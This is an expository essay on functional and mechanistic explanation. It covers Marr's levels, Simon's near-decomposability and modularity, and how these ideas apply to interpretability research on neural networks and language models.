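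Not everything inside a system belongs to a given mechanism. By Craver's test, a part belongs if an investigator can change the whole's behaviour by changing the part, and change the part's behaviour by changing the whole's. Jamming a coffee maker's valve stops the machine from brewing, and starting to brew makes the valve move. The manufacturer's logo fails both halves of the test. Povich notes problems with the test, but it explains why neuroscientists want to know both what happens to memory when a region is damaged and what happens in the region when someone remembers.

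A description of a mechanism may be only a sketch, with words such as "process" or "control" in place of missing details, or it may be complete but untested. More evidence can make an untested description well supported as it stands, but a sketch needs more detail.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) proposed that understanding an information-processing system means answering questions at three levels:

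- At the computational level, what does the system compute, and why does computing it help with the task?
- At the algorithmic level, how does the system represent its information, and what steps does it follow?
- At the implementational level, what physical material carries out the steps?

A child doing written addition and a binary adding machine compute the same function, addition. Their procedures differ somewhat because they use different notations, and their materials have almost nothing in common.

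Marr's work on vision shows why the computational level includes the question of why a computation is done. He proposed that an early stage of vision smooths the image slightly and then measures how its brightness changes from place to place. A simplified version, without the smoothing, works on a row of six points with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each point with two neighbours, the calculation adds the neighbours' values and subtracts twice the point's own. The third point gives 10 + 50 − 20 = 40, the fourth gives 10 + 50 − 100 = −40, and the second and fifth give 0. The switch from positive to negative between the third and fourth points marks the edge.

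This arithmetic helps an animal to see only because, in our environment, sharp changes in brightness that coincide at different scales correspond to physically significant boundaries, such as changes in depth or surface orientation (Egan, 2017, *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*). In another environment the same computation might be useless. The material that carries out the computation matters less at this level. Marr believed that the retina does roughly this calculation, and he also had a silicon chip that did it.

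Marr thought researchers could study the computational level fairly independently of the others, although he accepted that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. He also allowed that some problems might have no neat computational theory, because they are solved by many processes whose interaction can't be described more simply.

Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same thing, while levels of parts, with which they are easily confused, involve different things, one inside another. On Povich's definition, one thing is at a lower mechanistic level than another only if it is a component in the other's mechanism. A valve is a component of a coffee maker, but an algorithm is not a component of the function it computes, and a switch is not a component of an algorithm. Marr's three questions apply to parts of any size. For instance, the carrying circuit in a binary adder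 computes whether at least two of three marks are 1s. It can do so by checking each pair of marks in turn, and it consists of switches. Looking at smaller parts therefore does not automatically reveal an algorithm, and a researcher could describe every switch in the adder without noticing that the machine adds.

### Is a functional analysis an unfinished mechanism?

In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, with some structural details missing. Once researchers add these details, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. Piccinini and Craver conclude that psychological explanation is not autonomous, because it describes aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists study.

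Piccinini and Craver's best argument concerns the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. On this view, an account of how a child adds is true of the child only if something in the child performs the steps it describes. If psychologists give up every commitment about what the components do, they can no longer distinguish an explanation from a description that merely makes good predictions. Piccinini and Craver accept components that are spread out, provided researchers can detect them reliably.

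Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three claims here: that functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, that functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. The third claim is much the strongest. A road map and a satellite photograph may both represent the same city, but that doesn't make the map an unfinished photograph. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises a related objection, that Piccinini and Craver use considerations about what functional analyses should be to support a claim about what they are.

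Weiskopf argues from models that psychologists already use. One of them, ALCOVE, explains how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered examples, each represented as a point in a space with dimensions such as size and ear shape. Similarity falls as distance grows, and attention gives some dimensions more weight than others.

Suppose a new animal has the same ears as a remembered cat but differs by 2 units in size, and has the same size as a remembered dog but differs by 2 units in ear shape. A simple version of the model multiplies each difference by the attention given to that dimension, and an object at distance *d* has similarity *e*^(−*d*). If each dimension gets attention of 0.5, both distances are 1 and the model is equally likely to answer "cat" or "dog". If attention to ears rises to 0.75 and attention to size falls to 0.25, the distances become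 0.5 for the cat and 1.5 for the dog. The similarities are about 0.61 and 0.22, so the probability of "cat" is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.22), or about 73%.

The model explains why someone who starts to attend to ears changes their answer, without naming any part of the brain. Weiskopf argues that there need be no particular place where attention adjusts the dimensions. Yet the attention component meets the conditions that Craver sets for a real part. It has stable properties and plays a role in normal thinking, and researchers can detect it in several ways and manipulate it, for example by rewarding correct answers. Weiskopf accepts that evidence from the brain may help to confirm or refute such a model, but he claims that an accurate model of how the mind is organised can explain behaviour before anyone knows how the brain realises it.

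Another of his examples is less convincing. JIM, a model of object recognition, contains links that transmit signals infinitely fast, which its designers knew to be impossible. The links stand in for whatever allows distant groups of neurons to fire in step. This inaccuracy doesn't matter when explaining why people recognise an object as easily after it moves across the visual field. But the model is wrong about how long the synchronisation takes, and as an explanation of that timing it does look like a sketch.

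Egan defends a different kind of explanation, which names the mathematical function that a system computes. When people move their eyes, they can hold them at the new position for 20 seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so they cannot be relying on sight to keep them there. The leading hypothesis is that a network in the brainstem adds up the velocity signals that move the eyes. In mathematical terms, it integrates them:

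position now = starting position + ∫ velocity d*t*

If the eye starts at 0 degrees, moves right at 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second, and then left at 50 degrees per second for another tenth, the total is 10 − 5 = 5 degrees. A second network uses this total to set the tension of the eye muscles.

Egan argues that calling the system an integrator makes a long list of inputs and outputs intelligible. Mathematicians already understand integration, so the description covers movements that nobody has yet observed. The description, combined with the fact that adding up velocities gives a position, explains why the eye stays where it is. Some mechanists, such as Kaplan, object that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components of the mechanism. Egan replies that the values of these variables may instead correspond to states of the system that don't belong to any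 separate component. She agrees that a complete theory would also specify the algorithm and the neural hardware. Naming the function therefore explains why the system succeeds, but two integrators could still work in quite different ways.

### What evidence could settle

This dispute is partly about what the word "part" means. Piccinini and Craver would count any reliably detectable configuration of structural properties as a component. Weiskopf thinks that if mechanists accept parts that are spread across the brain, "mechanism" loses most of its meaning. The two sides could agree on every fact about how the brain controls attention and still disagree about whether ALCOVE describes a mechanism.

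Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, narrows the disagreement by asking what a researcher wants to explain. Her example is an experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. According to Rumana, people took equally long whether or not the number had been there. Someone who checked a six-item list in order and stopped at a match would need 3.5 comparisons on average when the number was present and 6 when it was absent. The equal times suggest that people checked the whole list in both cases.

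That is enough to explain why a person did not answer faster when the number was present, without mentioning any part of the brain. An explanation of everything that made a difference to one person's answer on one occasion would have to include the parts. Rumana concludes that the sketch argument works for this second kind of explanation but not for every explanation in psychology. She adds that even then, the argument depends on whether a task is simply something a mechanism does or has a structure of its own.

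Experiments could partly settle the remaining disagreement. Researchers could look for a pattern of brain activity, however widely spread, that changes how much one dimension counts without changing the remembered examples. Finding one would support the view that ALCOVE is a sketch of a mechanism whose details neuroscientists can fill in. Weiskopf's view would gain support if the model kept making correct predictions about new tasks and new ways of directing attention, but the neural activity behind its components overlapped too much to separate. In that case, adding spatial detail to the model would not improve those predictions.

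In other cases the detail matters. In the studies of word learning, for example, models based only on the speaker's intention failed when Samuelson and colleagues changed where the objects were. The commenter who describes these studies suggests comparing models by how many questions researchers can answer with them about what would happen if things were different. By that standard, the best explanation depends on the question. A neurologist who knows only that a network integrates velocity can predict where a healthy eye will come to rest after a new series of movements, but has to know how the network's cells do the integrating to predict what happens when a third of them die.

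## Near-decomposability and modularity

Someone who studies a system part by part assumes that what they learn about one part still holds when the parts work together. Whether it does depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. Simon (1962) in *The Architecture of Complexity* called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them.

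### Strong ties within, weak ties between

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that heat passes through easily. Here is a small version with invented numbers. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each, and only A2 and B1 touch across the wall between the rooms. Each entry shows how many degrees a cubicle warms or cools per hour for each degree of difference between it and the other cubicle.

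| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 0.4 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 0.4 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Simon's definition requires that no entry outside the blocks exceed a small number ε, here 0.01.

Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 14 and 6 degrees. After three hourly updates, they are at about 25.0, 24.7, 10.3 and 10.0. Each room has settled close to its own starting average, but the difference between the rooms takes about three days to halve. This illustrates the two properties that Simon gives for nearly decomposable systems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next. If every entry in the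 table were 0.2, each cubicle would depend equally on the other three, and there would be no benefit in treating any two of them as a subsystem.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because it depends on how small ε has to be. Simon notes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions between things that are far apart, so the parts of a brain or a network need not be compact. A single component with strong connections to many others can make a system harder to divide into parts. Simon had to adjust the definition for economies because consumers buy from nearly all industries, even though most industries deal mainly with a few others. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, raises a similar difficulty because any attention head can in principle affect every later one through it. The architecture alone therefore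 does not guarantee weak interactions.

Near-decomposability can save an investigator an enormous amount of work. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or 50 billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. Simon used the safe to explain how people solve problems, but the arithmetic applies equally to research. If an investigator can study ten parts separately, the total work is the sum of the work on each part, rather than the product, as it is when each part's behaviour depends on the exact state of all the others.

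### The two watchmakers

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature, and he used a parable to explain why. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

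Suppose the chance of an interruption is *p* = 0.01 for each part added. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora, by multiplying three ratios:

- Tempus has to complete 1 assembly for Hora's 111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts on average, and Hora about 5.
- Tempus finishes an assembly in only about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and Hora in about 9 of every 10 (0.99¹⁰), so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly.

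This gives 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, or roughly 4,000.

An exact calculation gives about half that. Let *E*(*n*) be the expected number of steps needed to add *n* parts without an interruption. The watchmaker must first get *n* − 1 parts in place and then add one more, which works with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise sends them back to the start. Therefore *E*(*n*) = (*E*(*n* − 1) + 1) / (1 − *p*), and it follows that

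*E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*

For Tempus, *n* is 1,000, which gives about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, *n* is 10, which gives 10.57 steps for each assembly and about 1,174 for the whole watch. Tempus therefore needs just under 2,000 times as many steps as Hora. Working continuously at a minute per step, Hora would finish in about 20 hours and Tempus in more than four years.

The difference comes from Simon's figure of five parts for Hora, which is the average work lost when an assembly is interrupted. Nine out of ten of Hora's assemblies are not interrupted and take the full ten steps, so Simon counted only about half of Hora's work. The parable still holds after this correction. A more important limit is that Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often interruptions occur. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of interruption per part, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long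 as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make.

Simon concluded that, among possible complex systems, only those with stable intermediate forms have time to evolve. He warned against taking the numbers seriously as biology. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also mention the theorists Richard Levins and William Wimsatt, who replied that parts of a complex system tend to specialise, which works against strict modularity.

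The parable is also about how a system is built, not how it behaves once it is finished. The gears in Hora's watch may press on one another just as hard as those in Tempus's. The parable is also hard to apply to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together rather than joining finished pieces, and an interrupted training run can resume from a saved copy. It therefore gives little reason to expect a trained network to be nearly decomposable.

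### Three ideas that people confuse

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly parts interact. Modularity, as the philosopher James Woodward describes it in *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), requires that it be possible in principle to change the behaviour of one part of a mechanism independently of the others. A fuller statement, which the blog post *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) quotes, requires each of the rules that govern the parts to be "independently changeable". A good representation of the mechanism then lets us see how its output would vary if we changed a part or its input.

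A system can be modular without being nearly decomposable, or nearly decomposable without being modular. In a binary adding machine, each column depends on the carry from the column to its right, so neighbouring columns interact strongly. Yet the machine is modular in Woodward's sense, because an engineer can replace or break the switches in one column without altering the rule by which any other column turns its inputs into outputs. If a single dial controlled heaters in both rooms of Simon's building, little heat would pass between the rooms, but nobody could change the heating rule in one without changing it in the other.

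Jerry Fodor meant something different when he called parts of the mind modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine marks of a module from his 1983 book, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter, a fixed place in the brain and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A system needs most of them, to an appreciable degree, to count as a module. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its input and the information it stores itself while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The process that estimates length has no access to the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal. Fodor thought that perception and language are modular in this sense and that reasoning and planning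 are not.

Encapsulation restricts the information a system can use, but not how strongly the system's output affects everything else, and it does not guarantee that the system can be changed separately. So evidence against Fodor's modules need not be evidence against functional decomposition. For example, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. This suggests that vision draws on hearing, which counts against Fodor's view that vision is encapsulated, but vision and hearing could still have components that an injury could damage separately.

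Woodward's idea is the most useful of the three for functional decomposition, provided it is applied to functions as well as to parts. Modularity is then the degree to which an investigator can change or remove one component function without disturbing the others. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that some modularity of this kind is necessary for understanding. On their view, someone who understands a system can correctly infer what would happen under different conditions, such as how a weaker phonological loop would affect digit span. Those inferences fail if every local change spreads through the system in ways that no manageable description captures.

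In *Modularity*, Cartwright argues that not all causal systems are "epistemically convenient". In a convenient system, a researcher can test a causal claim by varying one factor and observing what changes with it. An inconvenient system still has causes, but this method may not reveal them.

### When modularity arises

Evolution does not select designs for being easy to understand. When programmers imitate it by generating random designs, keeping the most successful and varying them again, the results are usually not modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because some new connection between the modules almost always improves performance. The can-collecting robot that Kuorikoski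 and Pöyhönen describe came from such a process.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that simulated evolution produces modular solutions, provided that the goal changes over time and the successive goals combine the same kinds of subgoal in different ways. When the goal stayed fixed, modular solutions did not evolve.

A simple circuit shows why this might happen. Suppose it receives four signals, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and must report whether *w* differs from *x* and *y* also differs from *z*. Later the goal changes to reporting whether either pair differs. A circuit that compares each pair separately and then combines the answers needs to change only its last step. A more tangled circuit might have done the first task with fewer components, but evolution would have to rework much of it for the second. The tangled circuit has this disadvantage only if the goal changes. Kuorikoski and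 Pöyhönen similarly explain the result by arguing that when one subtask changes, a modular system can adapt the corresponding operation without upsetting the rest.

According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates, and it can fail with other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this modular way. There are other explanations for the modularity of living things. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, selected simulated networks for both good performance and low connection costs. These became significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and also adapted better to new conditions. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules can arise even when goals stay fixed and connections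 have no cost, if the same genes have to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions and keep the old pattern in others.

Penalising connections can also produce modules in networks that learn by trial and reward. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), researchers applied such a penalty to networks that had to navigate simple environments, and separate modules emerged for movement along the two axes. Under a larger penalty, the networks came to use only information about the goal. Beyond a certain point, both their performance and the sparse pattern of connections collapsed. Too strong a penalty therefore destroys the capacity that engineers wanted to explain.

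It is hard to say which of these conditions language model training resembles. The goal is always to predict the next token, which suggests a non-modular solution. But one text requires grammar and arithmetic, and the next requires grammar and geography, so the model meets familiar subtasks in new combinations. It also has to behave differently in different contexts with the same weights. These considerations conflict, so researchers have to examine the trained networks themselves.

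### Units, rotations and slanted axes

A network can keep two functions separate even when they look mixed to a researcher examining individual units. In the earlier example, a layer had two units with activations 10 and 5. If one function uses the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 10, and another uses the reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 5, then both functions depend on both units. If a researcher sets the first unit to zero, the activations become (0, 5) and the readings change to 4 and −3, so both functions suffer. If the researcher ablates the first direction instead, the activations become (4, −3). The first reading is now 0, but the second is still 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

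Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three kinds of modularity along these lines. They look for two subspaces, which are sets of directions, one for each of two functions. A third, residual subspace holds everything else. The kinds differ in how freely the researcher may choose the directions:

- Unit-level modularity requires each function to have its own units, so a researcher may only sort the units into groups.
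- Orthogonal modularity allows a rotation, as in the example above, where the two directions are at right angles.
- Linear modularity also allows limited stretching and slanting, so that the directions for the two functions need not be at right angles.

Each kind of modularity implies the one before it. A network with unit-level modularity is therefore also modular in the other two senses, but a network can be modular in those senses without having unit-level modularity.

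Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back to themselves at each moment. The networks had 256 units and had learned 11 tasks of the sort that neuroscientists give to animals. The researchers trained a map to find one subspace sufficient for each of two tasks. Then they set each subspace to zero throughout new trials and measured how much accuracy fell. Their score is high when there is a clean double dissociation. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation should impair, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the drops on the task it should spare, then

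score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂)

with negative results counted as zero. For instance, if the two ablations cut their own tasks by 60 and 50 percentage points, and the other task by 10 and 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A perfect dissociation approaches 1.

One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers compared networks that used two rules, softplus and tanh, for turning a unit's total input into its output. Softplus is a smoothed version of the common rule that turns negative totals into zero. Tanh squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. Earlier work had found clusters of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

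| Rule | Separate units | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

For the tanh networks, the researchers first assigned units to tasks by how much each unit's activity varied in each task. A computer search for a better assignment raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08. So the tanh networks separate the two tasks fairly well, but along directions that no selection of units can isolate. Someone who ablated only units would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks were inseparable.

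The linear scores need careful interpretation because they are the best across all the settings the researchers tried and concern two tasks with nothing in common. When the researchers paired the comparison of two stimuli with the same comparison after a delay, the best linear score was 0.05 for softplus networks and 0.00 for tanh networks. A pair in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli scored no higher. This is not surprising, since both tasks in each pair require a comparison, and if a network uses one mechanism for both, losing it impairs both.

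For the same reason, the high scores fall short of a functional analysis. If a manufacturer puts a kettle and a toaster in one casing, an engineer can disable either without harming the other, but this doesn't show her how the kettle boils water. A functional decomposition of the delayed comparison would separate comparing from remembering, which are parts of one capacity, but a test that pairs two whole tasks doesn't separate the parts within either task.

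A second experiment comes closer, using networks that receive noisy evidence about both the motion and the colour of a stimulus, and a cue that determines which to report. Across ten tanh networks, neither a choice of units nor a rotation separated the two functions. Linear subspaces with 15 dimensions gave a score of about 0.28. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Ablating the colour subspace gave a matching result.

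The same networks show why ablation matters. The researchers also found the single direction from which they could best read the motion evidence, and another for colour. The readings were fairly accurate, but removing either direction changed performance by less than half a percentage point. The networks therefore did not depend on those directions to make their decisions, even though the information was present there.

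### What retrieval adds

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues used retrieval instead of ablation. They trained their maps on examples that shared one property and differed in another, such as photographs of different scenes in the same painter's style. Then they took a new image, found its nearest neighbours in each subspace, and counted how many shared its style or its content. In one image model, sorting the units hardly helped. Neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. After a rotation the ratio was about 7, and after a linear map about 16. The corresponding ratios for content were about 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. The method worked less well on ResNets, a family of models in which style was hard to retrieve from any subspace.

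Language models gave a similar result for grammar and meaning. One subspace mostly retrieved sentences with the same structure but different words, and the other mostly retrieved paraphrases. Again, rotations and linear maps separated the two far better than selecting units did. The researchers caution that the result is less striking for meaning than for grammar, because paraphrases often share words.

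Saha and colleagues say that these functions also dissociate under ablation, but the results they report for image and language models come from retrieval. Retrieval shows how a model arranges information, which can be a misleading guide to what the model uses, as the motion experiment shows. The researchers suggest removing the content subspace next, to see whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

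The controls suggest that the learned maps don't succeed merely because they are flexible enough to separate anything. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average in one comparison, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored about 0.01. Retrieval also fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels for content and style. When they tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it was, the method failed, as it should, because the content determines the digit.

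These controls cannot show that the researchers chose the right functions. Saha and colleagues decide in advance to look for motion and colour, or grammar and meaning, and the map finds the best way to divide the network between those two functions. A network might divide its work in some other way that nobody has thought to test. The method also handles only two functions at a time, and the residual subspace can contain information that matters to both.

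The results also complicate Simon's definition. His table of interaction strengths requires a list of parts, such as the cubicles. For a neural network, a table of interactions between units could have large numbers throughout, while a table for well-chosen directions might have them only within blocks. A finding that a network is not nearly decomposable therefore applies only to the parts the researcher chose.

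### Decomposing a classifier near its boundaries

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, approach the question from software engineering. They study classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of several categories, and ask whether a set of smaller networks, one for each category, can replace the original. Each smaller network is a copy of the original with some units removed, and it scores each input for its own category. The category with the highest score is the combined system's output.

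Earlier researchers mostly judged such decompositions by their accuracy on a set of test examples. Lee and colleagues argue that this is too lenient, because most test examples are easy. A decomposed model could agree with the original on all the obvious cases and still place the decision boundary between categories differently. They therefore concentrate on inputs near this boundary, where a small change would change the answer. They identify these inputs by a small gap between the two highest scores. For example, an article that scores 5.1 for sport and 4.9 for politics is much closer to the boundary than one that scores 9 and 2.

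In their experiments, a decomposition had to meet three conditions:

1. On the 20% of inputs with the smallest gaps, the decomposed model may disagree with the original at most 10% of the time, after an allowance for sampling error.
2. No two components may overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that either of them uses.
3. Every component must leave out at least 30% of the original network.

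The second condition excludes methods that give every category nearly the same subnetwork, which preserves the answers without separating anything. If one component uses units 1 to 4 and another uses units 3 to 6, they share two of six units, so their overlap is 0.33. One standard method for shrinking networks disagreed with the original on only 1% of the boundary cases, but its subnetworks had an overlap of 0.99.

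Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely preserve their boundaries under decomposition and that vision models often do not, but their results are mixed and cover too few cases to establish a general difference between language and vision. A small version of the language model BERT passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. The same type of model failed when it sorted news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Both vision models, a ResNet and a transformer called DeiT, failed on a standard set of small photographs. The transformer design cannot fully explain these results, since BERT and DeiT are both transformers.

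Lee and colleagues suggest that vision models spread the information about each category over many shared features, so nobody can isolate one category without damaging others. That may be right, but a search can also fail to find components because of the search method. On the encyclopedia task, their own method failed when it began by favouring the units with the largest weights, with disagreement rising to 13% and overlap to 0.92. It passed only when it began with no preference between units. The network was the same in both cases, so the first failure was not evidence about whether a good decomposition existed.

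Even the successful decomposition has weak components. The best of its 14 networks disagreed with the original on under 2% of its boundary cases, and the worst on about half. The whole model still did well because the final choice between the scores can compensate for one network's mistakes. An engineer could rely on the 14 networks together, but not on every one alone.

The 14 networks also do badly on Cummins's measures of explanatory interest. Each takes a whole encyclopedia entry and classifies it by topic, a task not much simpler than the original network's or very different in type. To explain how the original network classifies text, someone would still have to find out how one of the 14 recognises, say, that an entry is about a company.

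## Whether the method applies to artificial minds

The case for applying functional decomposition to trained neural networks rests on four premises:

1. A functional analysis explains a capacity by organisation, not by material.
2. Artificial systems have complex capacities.
3. Those capacities come from organised causal parts.
4. Investigators can find those parts and test what they do.

If all four are true of a system, investigators can use functional decomposition to explain what it does, even if nobody designed its algorithm. The argument does not require the system to work like a person, and several common objections are to the stronger claim that it does.

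### Organisation and material

Some explanations of a system hold whatever the system is made of. Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* compares two old IBM computers, the 709, which used vacuum tubes, and its transistor version, the 7090. Both ran the same programs in the same steps, so an explanation of how one runs a payroll program is also true of the other. An explanation of why one is slower, or how it breaks down, has to mention the tubes or transistors. Whether the material matters therefore depends on which capacity is being explained. Miłkowski thinks that information processing survives a change of material, but that some kinds of sensing may work in only one physical form.

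Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, doubts that brains can be divided up as computers can. Engineers separate the parts of a computer that process information from the parts that merely keep it running, but biologists find no such clear division in the brain. For example, they long thought that glial cells only supported the metabolism of neurons, which now appears to be wrong. This is a serious worry about brains, but it hardly affects artificial networks, because a network's weights and inputs determine its activations, apart from small rounding differences, whichever chips do the arithmetic.

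Two systems with the same capacity may be organised differently. Miłkowski uses Fodor's distinction between weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strong equivalence, where they also go through the same causal process. Cummins's two multiplying machines are only weakly equivalent. An investigator can analyse both, but can't use the analysis of one to explain the other.

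### Human performance without human principles

The language model Centaur shows how easily people overlook this difference. Its developers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well across many tasks, and the developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

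Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an ascription fallacy to credit Centaur with the principles that explain human performance because it matches that performance. Training rewarded Centaur for agreeing with human responses, so we should expect agreement whatever its internal processes are. Da Pelo and colleagues also tested other language models on the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards. These models had no special training on the task and were given only retrieved information about its structure, but they fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Centaur's developers had also reported that its internal activity became more similar to human brain activity during training, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without that training.

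These results are good evidence against inferring a human mechanism from human-like behaviour. They do not show that Centaur works differently from people, or even from the comparison models, which are also language models. Investigators can still analyse how Centaur predicts human choices in 160 experiments, which is a complex capacity. Da Pelo and colleagues compare such systems to aeroplanes, which do not fly as birds do. Engineers can still divide an aeroplane's flight into lift, thrust and control.

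### Do human categories name the right capacities?

Investigators have to identify a capacity correctly before they can analyse it, and the names they use for capacities mostly come from human psychology. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that separates pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects. The model may have an abstract representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happened to appear with animals in its training pictures. If it relies on backgrounds, it has no "animal concept" for a researcher to find.

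Researchers can also miss a capacity that a system has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses tests of false belief, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A child may fail such a test because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a language model that was not trained to answer questions may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation. Comparisons can also be unfair if people get instructions and practice trials and models get neither. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for dismissing a capacity because a system does not achieve it in a human way.

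Some human categories may not apply to models. People who say on a personality questionnaire that they enjoy parties also tend to say they are talkative, and psychologists explain such patterns by a trait such as extraversion. A model's answers can also be averaged into a score, but the score means little if the answers do not vary together in the same way. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared these patterns in people and three language models, using two established questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have such traits. If they do not, a functional analysis of a model's "extraversion" has nothing to explain.

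In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) argues that stronger claims need more evidence. Someone who uses a model to classify text may need to show only that the model is accurate and reliable. Someone who claims that the model simulates anxiety also needs controlled experiments and evidence that the test used actually measures anxiety. Lin recommends developing computational counterparts of psychological concepts instead of assuming that human measures carry over to models.

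A cautious alternative is to define capacities by behaviour alone. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists 14 domains, from perception to cultural competence, and 91 narrower skills, and makes no claim about the mechanisms behind them. Such a list identifies what needs explaining, but a network's internal parts may not correspond to the listed domains or skills.

Researchers can also treat a human category as a hypothesis. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) takes up a distinction that Mahowald and colleagues based on the human brain. Formal competence covers sounds, word forms, grammar and word meanings, which a specialised language network in the brain handles. Functional competence covers what people use language for, including reasoning, knowledge of the world and understanding other people. Researchers can test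 whether different components of a language model handle the two kinds of competence. If not, they should change their categories, as psychologists do when functions don't match parts of the brain.

None of this gives much reason to doubt that artificial systems have complex capacities. A model that can answer questions about geography, law and medicine has some complex capacity, even if "understanding" is the wrong word for it.

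### What a full analysis would leave open

A complete and correct analysis of how a language model answers moral questions would show whether it weighs considerations such as harm and broken promises or only reacts to familiar phrases. It would also show whether the model has a stable moral standpoint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. But the analysis would not show whether the model feels concern for anyone, which some accounts of moral competence require.

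Understanding raises the same problem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. It denies that language models have the human-like kind or are conscious. A functional analysis can explain functional understanding, but it cannot by itself settle whether models have human-like understanding or consciousness. Someone who believes the right organisation is enough for consciousness and someone who believes only living things can be conscious could accept the same analysis and draw different conclusions.

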